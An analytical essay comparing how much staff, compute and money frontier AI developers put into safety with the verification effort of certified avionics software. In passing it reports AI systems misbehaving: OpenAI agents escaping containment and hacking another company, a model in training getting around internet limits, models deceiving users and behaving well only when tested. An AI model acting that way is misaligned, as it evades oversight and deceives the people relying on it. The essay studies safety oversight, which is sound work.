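A more basic problem with counting papers is that AI developers keep most of their capability research secret, because it would help their rivals. Publishing safety research gives away less and improves a company's reputation. Suppose a developer has 100 research projects, ten of them on safety, and publishes 80% of the safety projects but only 10% of the others. Outsiders will see eight safety papers and nine others, so safety will look like 47% of the developer's research when the true share is 10%. A change in what the company publishes could also make the safety share appear to rise or fall without anyone changing jobs.

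### Job advertisements

Public job postings show which kinds of staff companies want more of. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, categorises the roles that were open in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related roles made up 31% at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier.

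Denain and Hutcheson give no separate figure for safety, but so much hiring in sales would tend to lower the share of staff who work on safety. This affects DeepMind much less, because Google's existing sales organisation distributes DeepMind's models.

An unsigned web page, *What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026), separates safety from other roles. In May 2026 it listed 18 openings at Anthropic in safety and alignment, 48 in trust and safety, and 25 in legal and compliance. It gives the combined 91 as 21% of the company's openings, which implies a total of about 430. Safety and alignment alone would be about 4%, or 15% with trust and safety included. The page is a weak source, but its figures for sales roles are close to those of Denain and Hutcheson, so its sorting of roles may be reasonable.

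Lindsay's categories show the same difficulty. Lindsay found that Anthropic had the most safety openings of the three companies and that OpenAI's alignment team wasn't hiring publicly. But Lindsay counted alignment and interpretability jobs as research, and security engineering jobs as safety, so a company looking for ten alignment researchers could appear to have no safety openings.

Even if every job advertisement were classified correctly, the counts would measure vacancies rather than staff, and one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. Counting the jobs open on a given day also overrepresents those that stay open longer. On a job board covering 94 companies, the median opening in alignment and interpretability lasted 41 days, compared with 19 days in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. A company that hired equal numbers for both would list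 roughly twice as many alignment jobs on a typical day. Counting new advertisements instead would correct for this, and is possible for Anthropic and OpenAI using the daily archive of postings on Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page.

### Staffing changes since the count

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026. The blogger Zvi found the figure on page 228 of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a US company files before selling shares to the public. Dividing the 119 safety staff from March by this figure would give a misleading share, because the company was growing quickly. Its personnel costs in the latest quarter were about 3.5 times those of a year earlier, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. Nearly two thirds of that quarter's cost was stock-based pay, so headcount may have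 grown much less than costs did.

The number of safety staff also changed. Anthropic reassigned about 150 engineers after incidents in 2026, more than Glass.ai had found in safety roles there in March. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported in July that AI companies were trying to strengthen their safety teams, and that OpenAI was offering $295,000 to $445,000 a year for a researcher on biological and chemical risks.

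Departures get more attention than hires, particularly at OpenAI. In 2023 the company set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work on the safety of much more capable systems. Within a year both men had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. It closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. At Anthropic, Mrinank Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026 and wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most. These events don't show the net change in safety staff, since a team's members may move to other safety work in the same company.

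OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026 as the company merged safety and research under one executive (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The merger might bring safety researchers closer to the people who build the models, but it also puts the executive who wants a model finished in charge of the people who might find a reason to delay it. It also makes safety staff harder to count from outside, because it removes one of the few visible boundaries between safety and other research.

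Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR, which was investigating how OpenAI's agents had escaped containment that summer and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. In posts that appear in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave his communication with METR as its only reason for firing him. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. In a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said it fired the researchers for violating its policies on sensitive information and that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety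 concerns.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Losing three people hardly changes a count in the hundreds. But the three also warned that their former colleagues would now be afraid to raise problems or to work closely with outside safety groups. If they are right, OpenAI could do less checking even with the same share of its staff working on safety.

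## How much compute and money frontier AI developers put into safety

Anthropic is the only large AI developer publicly known to have measured what part of its research compute goes to safety. On 17 September 2026, it reported that safety accounted for 6% of the compute it used for AI R&D in one sample week, 13 to 20 July. It also released measurements of how much of the research its own model, Claude, carries out and how closely the company oversees its AI agents, programs that do long tasks with little human direction.

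Wheatley (2026) notes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the release came days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down together. That timing helps explain why Anthropic chose compute as the unit. Anthropic described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", which makes it useful for checking whether a rival has really slowed down. Compute is a less natural measure of safety effort, since safety research usually needs less of it than model training does.

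### How Anthropic sorted the work

Anthropic counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work, so the 6% understates safety work by an amount that depends on how much of this mixed work there was. Splitting mixed work evenly would raise the safety share to 7% if it made up 2% of R&D compute, and to 16% if it made up 20%. A good deal of AI research could plausibly be mixed. For example, training a model to follow instructions more exactly makes it both safer and easier to sell.

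Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stricter rule as part of a standard way for AI companies to report their compute. They would count any project that improves capabilities as capability work, however much it also helps safety. Anthropic's rule, as Soni reports it, covers only work that serves both equally, so a project done mainly for safety presumably counts as safety even if it makes the model somewhat more capable. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, part of the 6% would probably count as capability work.

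Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, use a strict definition because they want to limit capability research, and they argue that mistaking capability work for safety work is much worse for that purpose than the reverse. They note that counting everything an AI company does as capability work would be simple and hard to cheat, though they prefer a narrower definition. Someone measuring a company's safety spending would worry more about mistaking safety work for capability work, since the broad rule would count all safety spending as capability spending.

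It is also unclear whether the 6% includes the monitoring of Anthropic's own agents. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, of which about 50 reach a human. Checking a billion decisions must take a fair amount of compute, but it takes very little staff time, so including it could noticeably change the safety share of compute but would hardly affect the safety share of staff.

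A single week is also a small sample, because safety's share of R&D compute changes as large training runs start and stop. Suppose safety work uses 6 units of compute every week, a large training run uses 50, and other capability work uses 44. Safety's share is 6%. If the freed chips stand idle or serve customers in the week after the run ends, the share rises to 12%. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, and a year of weekly figures would show how much of the 6% was due to timing.

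### What the 12% means

Anthropic published a second figure for the same week, about 12%, and news outlets disagree about what it measures. Soni, Mint, Infobae and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) report it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven R&D, the research done by AI agents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reports that AI-driven R&D made up 12% of all R&D compute, in which case the figure would not measure safety work.

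EconoTimes is almost certainly wrong. It published its article more than five weeks after the others, and no other article shares its reading. The stronger evidence is Soni's report that Anthropic called both figures conservative because it counts mixed work as capability work. That rule lowers a safety share but couldn't change the share of R&D that agents carry out, so Anthropic's explanation makes sense only if the 12% is also a safety share. The mistake is understandable, because Anthropic also discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and setting such a limit would require the number EconoTimes thought it had.

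If safety took 12% of the compute used for the agents' research and 6% of all R&D compute, the agents' research can't have used much more than half of the total, because otherwise its safety projects alone would have exceeded 6%. If it used a quarter, safety's share of the remaining R&D compute was 4%. If it used a tenth, that share was a little over 5%.

Safety's share of agents' research, at 12%, may be twice the 6% average because Anthropic gives agents more safety projects. It may also be higher because the largest training runs count as ordinary R&D rather than AI-driven R&D. Those runs use so much compute that leaving them out of the denominator would raise the safety share even if priorities were the same. If so, the 12% would be closer to safety's share of day-to-day research, and the 6% closer to its share of everything that goes into a new model.

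### Research, training and serving

R&D compute includes the long training run that produces a finished model, as well as trying out many ideas on smaller models beforehand, generating and filtering data, and testing the results. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* presents estimates of how much compute OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI use for research, training and inference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the compute a developer uses isn't the same as what it owns, because some developers mostly rent from cloud companies.

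In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on R&D and $2 billion on serving. A minority of the R&D compute went into the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. If OpenAI had devoted 6% of its R&D compute to safety, it would have spent $0.3 billion on that, or a little over 4% of its total compute spending.

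Dean and Larsen give an example of what a full disclosure might look like, using made-up numbers to illustrate the format.

| Use of compute | Part of all compute in the example |
|---|---|
| Capability R&D | 64% |
| Other R&D | 4% |
| Serving customers | 21% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

"Other R&D" is 5.9% of all R&D compute, very close to Anthropic's figure, but only 4% of the company's total compute. Adding the filters brings the share of total compute to 8%. Even 8% might not be the safety share, because other R&D could include narrow product work that makes the model neither safer nor more capable. A company could accurately report 4%, 6% or 8% for the same fortnight, as long as it said what the figure covered.

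### What Anthropic's prospectus discloses

The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* describes a draft of Anthropic's S-1 prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September. Anthropic did not disclose in the draft how much it had spent on safety research. It told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers.

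Anthropic filed the prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the company had revenue of $16.3 billion, computing and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion, and an operating loss of $693 million. The net loss of $80.7 billion came mostly from an accounting charge that grew as the company's valuation rose. None of the costs reported from the filing is labelled as safety. American accounting rules require a company to report its total R&D spending but not to divide it by purpose, so the lack of a safety figure is not a sign of unusual secrecy.

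Anthropic's IPO filing includes a $200 million commitment to work with governments on how AI changes economies and societies, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The work may well be worthwhile, but the commitment isn't safety spending, because it doesn't fund safety research, evaluation, safeguards or security and won't make a model less likely to cause harm.

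Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. A delay like this can cost a company more than a large research team does, but it wouldn't appear in any total of safety spending.

Compute and skilled people probably limit Anthropic's safety work more than money does. The company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It has also signed agreements for computing power, chips and data centres worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, according to a New York Times tally cited by The Indian Express, so less of that cash is available for other spending than the total suggests. Even so, Anthropic could easily pay for more safety researchers if it could find them.

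Zvi thinks Anthropic played down in the filing both the danger of AI and its willingness to bear real costs for safety. He persistently criticizes AI companies on this subject, but the incentive he describes is real. A company writes a prospectus for investors, who may not like to hear that it will give up revenue for safety. In a blog post about slowing AI development, the same company has reason to make its safety work look substantial. It would be useful if the company gave both audiences the same figure for how much it puts into safety.

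The filing is preliminary, and Anthropic may still change it. Zvi expects the next amendment to add third-quarter results, but those would show safety spending only if the company chose to report it separately.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic explains this duty on the cover of the filing. The duty leaves the directors free to decide how much to spend on safety.

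### A rough conversion into dollars

No total has been published, so the figure can only be estimated. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025. If 6% of that went to safety, safety compute cost about $0.25 billion. The company's operating expenses that year were about $12.65 billion (revenue of about $4.6 billion plus an operating loss of $8.06 billion). On these assumptions, safety compute was roughly 2% of operating expenses.

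The estimate applies a share from one week of July 2026 to costs from 2025, though the share in 2025 may have been higher or lower. It treats training spending as all R&D compute spending and assumes that an hour of compute costs the same for safety projects as for other work. It also leaves out staff costs, which may exceed compute costs in safety research.

Some of these assumptions can be tested. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on all compute in 2025, and R&D compute can't exceed that, so applying the 6% to the total gives an upper limit. The accounts for the first half of 2026 are closer in time to the sample week, but they don't establish how much of the compute was for R&D. The third row below assumes that R&D's share of compute was the same as training's share in 2025, about 56%.

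| Period | Compute to which the 6% applies | Safety compute | Operating expenses | Safety compute as part of operating expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.1 billion, training | $0.25 billion | $12.65 billion | 1.9% |
| 2025 | $7.33 billion, all compute | $0.44 billion | $12.65 billion | 3.5% |
| First half of 2026 | $5.0 billion, assumed R&D | $0.30 billion | $17.0 billion | 1.8% |
| First half of 2026 | $8.95 billion, all compute | $0.54 billion | $17.0 billion | 3.2% |

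The result stays between about 2% and 3.5%, so the uncertainty about R&D compute isn't very important. The rule on mixed work could matter more, because every figure in the last column would double if the true safety share of R&D compute were 12% instead of 6%.

Including staff costs would probably raise safety's share of spending only slightly. If each of the 119 people in the outside count of Anthropic's safety staff cost $1 million in 2025, a deliberately high assumption, they would add $0.12 billion, or about 1% of the company's expenses that year.

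### OpenAI's promise of 20%

When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years to aligning superintelligence. This was widely shortened to 20% of OpenAI's compute, a far bigger promise because it would also cover compute secured later.

The words "to date" fixed the amount at the level of July 2023, while OpenAI's total compute kept growing. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of capacity by then and doubled its capacity every year, it would have 800 units by July 2026. If the promise meant that 20 units would always be available for the work, OpenAI could keep it in full by using only 2.5% of its capacity. If the 20 units were a total to be spread evenly over four years, the share would be about 0.6%. Anthropic's 6% is a share of the R&D compute in current use, so it could be the larger commitment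 despite the smaller percentage.

OpenAI seems not to have delivered even this. In May 2024, after OpenAI dissolved the team, Jeremy Kahn's Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* reported that the team had never come close to getting its 20%. Kahn relied on about half a dozen unnamed people who knew how the team worked. They said that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that there was confusion about what the promise meant, including whether the compute would come in equal yearly amounts or mostly at the end. Unnamed former colleagues may have grievances, but Leike wrote publicly when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

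More than three of the four years remained, so in a narrow sense OpenAI hadn't yet broken its promise. Then, in August 2024, it changed the terms when its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". That computing power no longer had to go to research on controlling highly capable AI. Depending on the definition, it might now go to misuse filters and security, some of which OpenAI couldn't operate without. No publicly known figure shows whether OpenAI has met either version of the commitment.

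OpenAI has since published other kinds of information. Soni reports that in September 2026 it began releasing regular accounts of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. In November it showed how its models' perplexity had improved during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and proposed this as a way to track the pace of AI development, according to Zvi's *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It indicates capability, but not what share of its compute a company uses for safety. Google DeepMind's safety share is not publicly known either, and its parent company, Alphabet, includes DeepMind's costs in larger totals.

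If other companies published a share, someone would have to check it. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures like the 6%. Dean and Larsen want companies to go further by logging the purpose and computing time of every job, publishing the totals perhaps every two weeks, and describing a random sample of about 30 projects that the company classified as something other than capability work. An independent auditor would then verify the result. Dean and Larsen argue that strong additional checks could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. If they mean six percentage points of a company's compute, such an audit could confirm that a developer had stopped most of its capability research, but it could entirely miss a safety programme as large as Anthropic's.

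## Comparing the two shares on matched definitions

Certified software projects spend roughly half their effort on verification. By the outside count, 3.4% of staff at four AI developers work on safety, and Anthropic put the safety share of its R&D compute at 6%. The verification share is about eight to fifteen times as large as these safety shares, but the figures cover different kinds of work, which overstates the gap in some ways and understates it in others.

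### Testing that counts on one side only

Almost every test of flight software counts toward the verification share, however minor the function, including a test that a cockpit display shows the time to the next waypoint. An AI developer would normally file a test of whether its model adds up a column of figures correctly under capability or product quality. That test would be missing from the company's safety share, even though a wrong sum could lead a nurse to give the wrong dose.

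The denominators also differ, because the staff count includes salespeople and lawyers, but verification shares exclude them. Safety staff make up 3.4% of all employees at the four AI developers. If half of those employees do technical work, including all the safety staff, then safety staff make up 6.8% of technical employees. Half is a guess, because the companies don't publish the fraction.

Comparing money is harder still, because an avionics project spends mostly on engineers' time and an AI developer spends mostly on chips. Compute and infrastructure made up a little over half of Anthropic's operating expenses in the first half of 2026. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts that bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023. If an avionics firm that spends half its budget on verification doubled that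 budget to rent chips, and used none of them for verification, its verification share would fall from 50% to 25% even though its engineers ran the same tests.

Labour is therefore the fairest unit, although AI developers automate a lot of their testing and pay for it in compute instead of salaries.

### Applying methods and inventing them

An avionics tester applies established methods such as MC/DC, while many safety researchers at AI developers are still inventing theirs. If ten of these researchers spend a year trying to detect whether a model is hiding its intentions, all ten count towards the safety share, even if they never check a product the company sells.

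Avionics also needed research, but much of the money came from other budgets. The FAA commissioned both NASA's study of the argument behind DO-178C and Romanski and DeWalt's study of reverse engineering. Researchers at Inria, a French public research institute, developed CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. The members of a joint committee of RTCA and its European counterpart spent years writing DO-178C at their employers' expense. Engineers at Boeing and Rockwell Collins wrote an influential 1994 paper on how to apply MC/DC. None of this work appears in the budget of a particular aircraft project.

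AI developers can't borrow as much. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, described AI risk management as "still in its infancy" and thought that research alone could easily take decades to bring it to maturity. He recommended that companies adopt rough safety commitments early and keep revising them, as they would the first version of a product. Karnofsky joined Anthropic soon afterwards, and his advice suits a company that wants to keep releasing models. But his description of the field seems right, and the field's immaturity makes it hard to separate research from evaluation. Building the first test for a new danger is research, while running that test on the next five models is much closer to verification.

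Leaving research out of the safety share would lower it and widen the gap. Counting more of the developer's ordinary testing would narrow it.

### Matching the activities one by one

The table pairs six activities in certified software with the nearest work at an AI developer. A behaviour specification is a document describing how a model should act. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find failures, and a system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a new model.

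| Certified software | AI developer | Where the match fails | Public data on the AI developer's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | Writing and reviewing a behaviour specification | Much of the text is too general to test, and it can't cover everything a model might do | None |
| Testing against requirements | Evaluations | Many look for abilities that nobody specified | Part of Anthropic's 6% of R&D compute |
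| Structural coverage | Red-teaming | Coverage is complete at 100%, while red-teaming has no natural end | Hours, in some system cards |
| Independent checking | External testing | The developer chooses the testers and what they may see | Hours, in some system cards |
| Configuration control | System cards | Some results may come from an earlier version of the model | None |
| In-service monitoring | Agent monitoring and misuse filters | The AI monitor can block an action before it happens | Number of decisions checked, but not the cost |

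Coverage analysis and red-teaming both look for what the planned tests missed. A coverage tool can list every line that didn't run, but when a red team finds nothing, the model may be robust or the team may have run out of time or ideas.

The last two rows fall outside the verification share in avionics. Configuration control, which keeps an exact record of every version and its evidence, has six DO-178C objectives, separate from the 43 for verification. Monitoring in service happens after the development budget has closed. An AI developer might count both as safety work, which would raise its share without any extra checking before release.

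Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic's monitor for its own agents usually checks an action within seconds. This monitoring is more intensive than anything an airline does with fault reports. The closest equivalent on an aircraft is probably in the flight-control computers. In Airbus's design, one channel calculates a command and a second channel, with different software, checks it. Airbus would treat the second channel as part of the product and verify it too, so the cost of building it isn't a verification cost.

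The value of an external review depends heavily on the terms of access. METR spent part of 2026 reviewing how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and concluded in November that development was going about twice as fast as a year earlier. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. METR was free to reach its own conclusions, but Anthropic redacted much of the published report. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued, plausibly, that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. An aviation authority also keeps manufacturers' secrets, but the manufacturer doesn't decide what the authority may see.

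### The testing that one release received

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that more than 400 external testers and experts spent over 9,000 hours red-teaming the model, which OpenAI released in August 2025. In one two-week campaign, two outside groups looked for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in something the model reads, such as a web page, that make it act against its user's wishes. They reported 47 findings, ten of them notable, and OpenAI updated its safeguards before the release.

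OpenAI also measured how often the model deceived its users. In conversations resembling real ChatGPT traffic, an automated monitor flagged 2.1% of the reasoning model's responses as deceptive, a clear improvement on the 4.8% for o3, an earlier model. An avionics test has an expected result that the software either produces or doesn't, but the system card sets no limit for deciding whether 2.1% is a pass.

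OpenAI's outside testers spent 9,000 hours, which is about 22 hours each and five person-years in total at 1,800 working hours a year. The two-day figure from Sun and colleagues implies 80 to 91 person-years for just the low-level tests of a 250,000-line avionics program. But the software's maker does those tests itself, so the accredited evaluator who reviews an avionics project at four stages is a closer match for OpenAI's outside testers. Those reviews probably take much less than five person-years, so OpenAI may have bought more outside hours than an avionics project does. The card doesn't give the hours that OpenAI's own staff spent on testing, which matter most for a comparison with the verification share.

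In dollars, too, compute is far larger than the other costs. At $200 an hour, the outside red-teaming would have cost about $1.8 million, less than 0.05% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. A hundred times as many hours would still have cost less than 4% of that spending.

GPT-5 is several releases old, and newer models that can act on their own for hours need different tests. OpenAI may well do more testing now.

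### Robinson's case for redundancy

David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, is one of the people best placed to judge that testing. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, probably including GPT-5, and helped draft the company's policy on catastrophic risks, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. The Atlantic published his essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken* on 3 October 2026.

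Robinson argues that AI developers should work more like nuclear power plants and airlines, with layers of safeguards and slow, careful planning. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes him as saying that OpenAI and its rivals build frontier AI with "far less redundancy and rigor", even though an irreversible loss of control would do more harm than any meltdown. He gave an example of redundancy in a radio interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026): an aircraft mechanic who slept badly may tick the wrong box, but other safeguards keep that mistake from causing a crash.

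If a mechanic misses one fault in 100, and an inspector who checks separately also misses one in 100, both will miss the same fault only once in 10,000 cases. If the inspector trusts the mechanic's ticked box instead, the second check adds almost nothing. Two separate checks also protect less than this calculation suggests if both people miss a fault for the same reason, for example because it is behind a panel that neither opens. The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* reports Robinson's similar concern about AI, that models are getting better at noticing when someone is testing them. If a model behaves well only during tests, running more evaluations might not reveal the problem.

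His examples include a recent incident in which a model in training got around limits on its internet access. Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically, as it should have. Redundancy arguably worked in part, because the alert got through when the shutdown failed, but an alert is a much weaker safeguard than an automatic shutdown if the model can do its damage before anyone reads the alert.

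OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also told Bloomberg it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. OpenAI did hold back a model that same week, shelving the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed the company's own safety tests, and more outside testers and better monitoring would add layers of the kind Robinson wants. But OpenAI didn't say how many people or how much compute it was adding. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was similarly vague in August, when he said in an interview quoted by Zvi that the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research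 and monitoring.

Robinson doesn't give figures for staff or compute either, so his essay can't show that OpenAI's safety share is too low. He does offer some evidence about workload in Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, where he describes a team so busy building and testing systems that it had very little time for larger changes. A team could be that busy at any safety share if launches came quickly enough.

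Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* sets out the two changes he asks for. AI companies should rely more on the safety expertise of other fields, and they need new science to ensure that much more capable models make safe choices when nobody is watching. OpenAI could start on the first straight away, since independent sign-off and tested shutdown systems are known methods that need no scientific breakthrough. Even a young field that has to experiment with its methods can have a second person check that the shutdown works, so Karnofsky's account excuses less than it might seem to.

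### Recalculating the AI developer's share

A narrow definition of the safety share covers safety research only. A middle definition adds evaluation and safeguards, and a broad one adds all other testing of models. The Glass.ai count is the best starting point for the labour figures. Its definition was close to the middle one, although it also included security staff.

If Glass.ai found every safety worker and half of all staff are technical, the middle share is about 7% of technical staff. If it missed half the safety workers, the share is about 14%. Two rough sources suggest that around a third of safety workers do research, which would make the narrow share roughly 2 to 5%. The number of Anthropic researchers on the September 2025 list was about a third of the number of safety staff Glass.ai later found at the company. The May 2026 job listings had Anthropic openings in safety and alignment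 and in trust and safety, and 27% of these were in safety and alignment.

Estimating the broad share requires a more speculative assumption, that the remaining technical staff spend 25 to 50% of their time on testing, as people in ordinary software do. If m is the middle share and t is the fraction of those staff's time that goes to testing, the broad share is m + (1 − m)·t, which ranges from 30% to 57%.

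| Definition | Share of technical labour | Basis | Share of R&D compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: safety research | 2–5% | Guess from two outside counts and job listings | Less than 6% | Anthropic's figure, which also includes evaluation |
| Middle: plus evaluation and safeguards | 7–14% | Outside count, with guesses for missed and technical staff | About 6%, plus any safeguards | Anthropic's figure for one week; no data on safeguards |
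| Broad: plus all model testing | 30–57% | Guess from ordinary software | Unknown | No public data |

Anthropic's 6% is the only figure that a company measured itself. It is higher than Anthropic's share would be under the narrow definition, because it includes evaluation, and probably lower than under the middle one, because it leaves out most misuse filtering. For OpenAI, the closest figure to the narrow definition is several years old. The Superalignment team got only around 1 to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware, according to a New Yorker report summarised by Tech Brew. If all of that was R&D compute, and R&D made up the same share of OpenAI's compute as in 2024, the team got about 1.4 to 2.8% of R&D compute. Other teams at OpenAI also did safety research, so the company's total share under the narrow definition was higher.

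Companies could replace most of the guesses with data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how researchers divide their time and how R&D spending splits between labour and capital such as compute. The aim is to learn whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, but the same records would also show the share of labour spent on safety.

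### How much of the gap survives

If all checking counts on both sides, the share is 40 to 60% for certified software and 30 to 57% for AI developers, so there may be hardly any gap. That result depends heavily on the doubtful assumption that AI researchers test as much as ordinary software engineers. A researcher who runs a benchmark to choose between two ways of training a model is experimenting rather than checking, because the model has no requirement to meet. If the other technical staff spent only 10% of their time on checking, AI developers' share would be 16 to 23%, and certified software's would be roughly two to four times as high.

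A comparison that leaves out ordinary product testing is more useful for studying incentives, because any firm has to make its product work well enough to sell. In the earlier example, where certification adds 30% to a project's cost, the added verification is 23% of total effort, or 12% if only half the extra money pays for verification. The closest match at an AI developer is evaluation. Taking research out of the middle definition leaves about 5 to 9% of technical labour, some of which goes to security or to building safeguards. If half of that remainder is evaluation, evaluation makes up about 2 to 5% of technical labour. On these assumptions, certified software projects still devote roughly 2.5 to 10 times as large a share of effort to safety-related checking.

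An error in the staff count would have to be large to close this gap. On the same proportions, evaluation would reach 12% of technical labour only if 36% of technical staff worked on safety, which would mean that Glass.ai had found fewer than one in five of them. Automated testing is a better reason for doubt, because a few engineers can run thousands of evaluations overnight. But that work uses compute, and all of Anthropic's safety research and evaluation together used about 6% of its R&D compute, excluding any mixed projects that it counted as capability work.

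AI developers therefore probably put a smaller share of their effort into checking for safety than makers of certified software do. The size of the difference is much less certain, and the raw factor of fifteen is probably too high. Including the safety assessment of the whole aircraft, which the verification share usually omits, would widen the gap again.

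## Approval before sale: who requires evidence of safety

An aviation authority sets the cost model's threshold E for flight-control software, and a maker whose evidence falls short of it earns nothing from the product. As of December 2026, no law in force in the United States or the European Union sets a comparable threshold for a frontier AI model. Developers must publish documents and report incidents, and some will soon face audits, but they decide themselves when a model is ready for release.

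### How an airliner gets approved

The manufacturer of a new airliner applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which approves the design. They first agree on the certification basis, the list of rules the design must meet. It normally contains the rules in force on the date of the application, plus special conditions for features those rules don't cover. An application for a large aeroplane is valid for five years, so a slow project may have to meet newer rules.

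The aircraft rule 14 CFR 25.1309 requires stricter evidence where a failure could do more harm. Engineers describe each failure condition, an effect on the aircraft and the people aboard such as the loss of all pitch control, and rate its severity. A catastrophic condition must be extremely improbable, which FAA guidance puts at about once in a billion flight hours, and no single failure may cause it. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to fly a billion hours.

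Engineers can reach such figures for hardware by combining parts. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This arithmetic doesn't work for software, because two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Engineers rely on DO-178C's software levels instead.

In advisory circular AC 20-115D, the FAA accepts DO-178C, which is not a regulation, as one way to show that software meets the rules. A firm may propose another method, but it would have to persuade the FAA that the method works as well, so nearly every firm follows DO-178C.

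The four reviews of the software take place during development. In the first, reviewers read the plans, including one that states the software level and how the maker will meet each objective. In the second, they sample the requirements, design and code and follow some of the traces between them. The third covers tests and coverage. In the fourth, reviewers check that the finished version matches its records and that the maker has justified every problem it left open. Reviewers can send work back at any review, so leaving the evidence until the end is risky.

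The FAA has too few engineers to make every finding itself, and US law lets it delegate. It appoints designated engineering representatives, who may be independent consultants or employees of the manufacturer. A large manufacturer can also hold an Organization Designation Authorization, which lets a unit of its own staff make findings on the FAA's behalf.

Airlines pay most of an aircraft's price on delivery, so a manufacturer still waiting for a certificate may have spent billions and earned very little. Boeing launched the 777X in 2013 and planned the first delivery for 2020, but in October 2025 it moved the date to 2027.

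Requiring approval before sale can affect safety spending more than a modest fine would. Suppose a firm would spend 20 on safety evidence if left alone, approval requires spending 50, and the product would earn 200 before that cost. The firm spends 50, because without approval it can't sell the product and loses the 200. If the only penalty were a fine of 10, the firm would still spend 20 and pay the fine, because the additional evidence would cost 30.

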